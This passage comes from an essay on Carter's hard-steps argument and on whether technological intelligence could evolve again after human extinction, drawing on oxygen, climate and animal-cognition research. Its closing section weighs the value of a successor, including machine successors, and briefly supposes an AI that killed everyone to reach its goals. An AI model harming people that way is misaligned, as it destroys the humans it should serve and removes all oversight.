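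| Estimate of the time left | Billion years | Hard steps implied |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's remaining hydrogen-burning life, as in 1983 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Oxygen, Ozaki and Reinhard | 1.08 | 4.1 |
| Land plants, Graham and colleagues, longest case | 1.86 | 2.4 |
| Plants, Haqq-Misra and Wolf, shortest and longest cases | 1.35–1.87 | 3.3–2.4 |

Carter's estimate rose from one or two steps to five or six when the expected time left shrank, and newer climate models push it back down. The longer estimates of the time left are also uncertain. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that strong chemical reactions on the sea floor would take nearly 300 million years off the figure of 1.86 billion. Random scatter is a bigger problem. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg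 and colleagues (2021) cite an analysis in which as many as 12 steps would still fit the dates.

A technological species might lose the oxygen it needs before the last animals did. Daniel Mills and colleagues report that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and that an open fire needs about 88 per cent. But Ozaki and Reinhard's estimate may be too short, because they used a type of climate model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf think exaggerates warming. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) recommends that future estimates combine a three-dimensional climate model with full oxygen chemistry. Until then, a billion years is a reasonable round figure.

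### Only the last steps would need repeating

The formula's average gap of 0.9 billion years describes only planets where every step succeeded, not how long a step usually takes. It therefore doesn't imply that the billion years remaining would be enough for one more step. If the last step really was hard, a second success within a billion years would be unlikely by definition.

A war that killed every human would leave bacteria, animals and other life whose cells have nuclei, so life would not have to start again. Suppose each hard step has a typical waiting time of 10 billion years (an invented figure) and a billion years remain.

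| Hard steps to repeat | Chance of completing them |
|---|---|
| One | 9.5% |
| Two | 0.5% |
| All five | 1 in 13 million |

If the step from clever animals to technology isn't hard, and typically takes 200 million years, the chance that technological intelligence would return is above 99 per cent. The answer depends on how hard that last step was, which Carter's argument does not show because it concerns the whole chain of steps.

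Which animals survived would also matter. Chimpanzees are the obvious candidates, but there are only a few hundred thousand of them, all in tropical Africa, and adults usually weigh more than 25 kilograms. A famine severe enough to kill people on every continent would probably kill the apes too, since people can fish, store food and light fires. Apes would have a better chance if a disease specific to humans had killed the survivors of the war, though they catch many human diseases. Small monkeys, rats, parrots and crows would be more likely to survive a long winter. Humans evolved from small mammals in the 66 million years after the asteroid, and a billion years is about fifteen times as long.

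Several of the changes of the past 500 million years, such as vertebrates moving onto land, larger brains and language, could have been hard steps even though they followed one another fairly fast. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) extended Carter's model to include disasters that could undo a step, and made complex life more vulnerable than simple life. In their model, on planets where intelligence still appeared, the vulnerable steps had come quickly and close together, because slow progress would have left time for a disaster to reverse it. A mass extinction that removed the larger-brained animals might leave more than one hard step to repeat.

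### Clever animals and one technological species

Better evidence on the last step comes from other animals. Crows make and use tools. Apes, wolves and dogs can follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. Biologists call it convergent evolution when different lineages evolve the same trait separately, and it suggests that the trait is not a fluke. Daniel Mills and colleagues quote a review of animal cognition that found no higher ability in humans without some precursor in other species.

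No other living species has combined these abilities into a technology that improves from one generation to the next. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only humans evolved this kind of intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there could be many routes to it, each unlikely, whose chances add up. Natural experiments tend to favour Mayr. Australia and South America had plenty of mammals and were cut off from other continents for tens of millions of years, but neither produced a toolmaking civilisation before people arrived. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add that animals big enough to carry a human-sized brain have existed for hundreds of millions of years.

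Daniel Mills and colleagues suggest that human intelligence may look unique because humans drove out their competitors. Neanderthals made tools and used fire, and researchers still debate whether modern humans caused their extinction. If competition from humans has kept other intelligent species from emerging, human extinction would remove that obstacle. This would explain why there is no second technological species now, but not why there was none during the 300 million years when land vertebrates existed and people did not. Mills and colleagues also mention that an industrial civilisation in the distant past might have left no recognisable trace, but a lack of traces is hardly evidence that one existed. Neanderthals are also weak evidence that human-like intelligence would evolve again, since they and modern humans inherited large brains from a common ancestor.

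### Rare luck or a planet that took time to get ready

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used Bayes' rule to test Carter's argument against the fossil dates. They considered four changes: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they first treated every order of magnitude of waiting time as equally likely, from the division time of a fast bacterium to 10 billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that nobody could observe a history in which intelligence failed to appear.

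Before including the dates, the analysis gave an 18 per cent probability that intelligence had more than a 1 per cent chance of evolving in the Earth's lifetime. Including them reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent. The fossil record can rule out very short waiting times, because quick steps would have happened sooner, but it can hardly rule out very long ones. The result therefore depends on the upper limit assumed for waiting times. With four steps, even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had better than a one in ten chance would require assuming that no step typically takes more than about 16 billion years.

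Daniel Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. A change can look unique because the other lineages that made it have vanished. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a single event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if those had died out in the distant past, nobody would know about this second case. The first lineage to make a change may also prevent others from repeating it, by taking the available food and space or by altering the environment.

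They argue that humans arrived late because the Earth was not ready for them earlier. Oxygen reached levels that people could live with only about 400 million years ago, so the planet has been suitable for them for about 9 per cent of its history. Applying the earlier division to this shorter window gives 0.4 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.4 of a hard step. The timing of human evolution would then not be evidence for any hard step since oxygen rose, but nor would it be evidence against a single one, because with one hard step, success is equally likely at any point in the window.

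Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which the last changes had to wait for oxygen and for vertebrates on land. They still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that intelligence had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. They also ask why cells with nuclei, which needed little oxygen, took so long to appear. Daniel Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved hard steps, and say that researchers still need to work out what conditions each change required.

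The disagreement matters less for a world that had just lost its humans, because both sides could be right about the early steps and wrong about the last. If the planet is ready now, as Daniel Mills and colleagues argue, a successor would not have to wait for oxygen, but it might still need an unlikely change in the brain. Treating every order of magnitude from 10 million to 10 trillion years as equally likely for that change gives about a 38 per cent chance of a repeat within a billion years. Raising the upper limit to the one Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used would cut that to 19 per cent, without any new evidence about animals. Animal intelligence would almost certainly survive, but nobody has good grounds for a precise estimate of the chance that technology would return.

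### Machines, and the value of a successor

Machines might preserve intelligence after humans died out, so that it would not have to evolve again. They would have to keep running without people to supply power and spare parts, which no present AI could do. An AI that could do so would not need plants or breathable air, so the limits on animal life would not apply to it.

An intelligent species that evolved after human extinction could not give the dead the rest of their lives. Human languages, music and friendships would also end, even if the new species studied their remains. But many philosophers think extinction is much worse than the deaths alone, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the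 war that kills 99 per cent. His argument is somewhat weaker if another species would take humanity's place. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a successor whose future would be half as valuable as the human one, it would replace a tenth of the lost value on average.

The figure for value is even harder to defend than the figure for chance. A species descended from monkeys or crows would probably be able to feel pleasure and pain, as its ancestors could, though it might be crueller or kinder than humans. A machine civilisation, however, could be extremely capable and have no experiences at all, and on many views nothing in it would then be good or bad for anyone. Successors could fulfil humanity's potential, in Ord's sense, only if they did something worthwhile. An AI that had killed everyone to reach its goals would be unlikely to do so. An AI left alone by an accident, such as a war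 that began with a false alarm, might have better values, provided its makers had managed to instil them.
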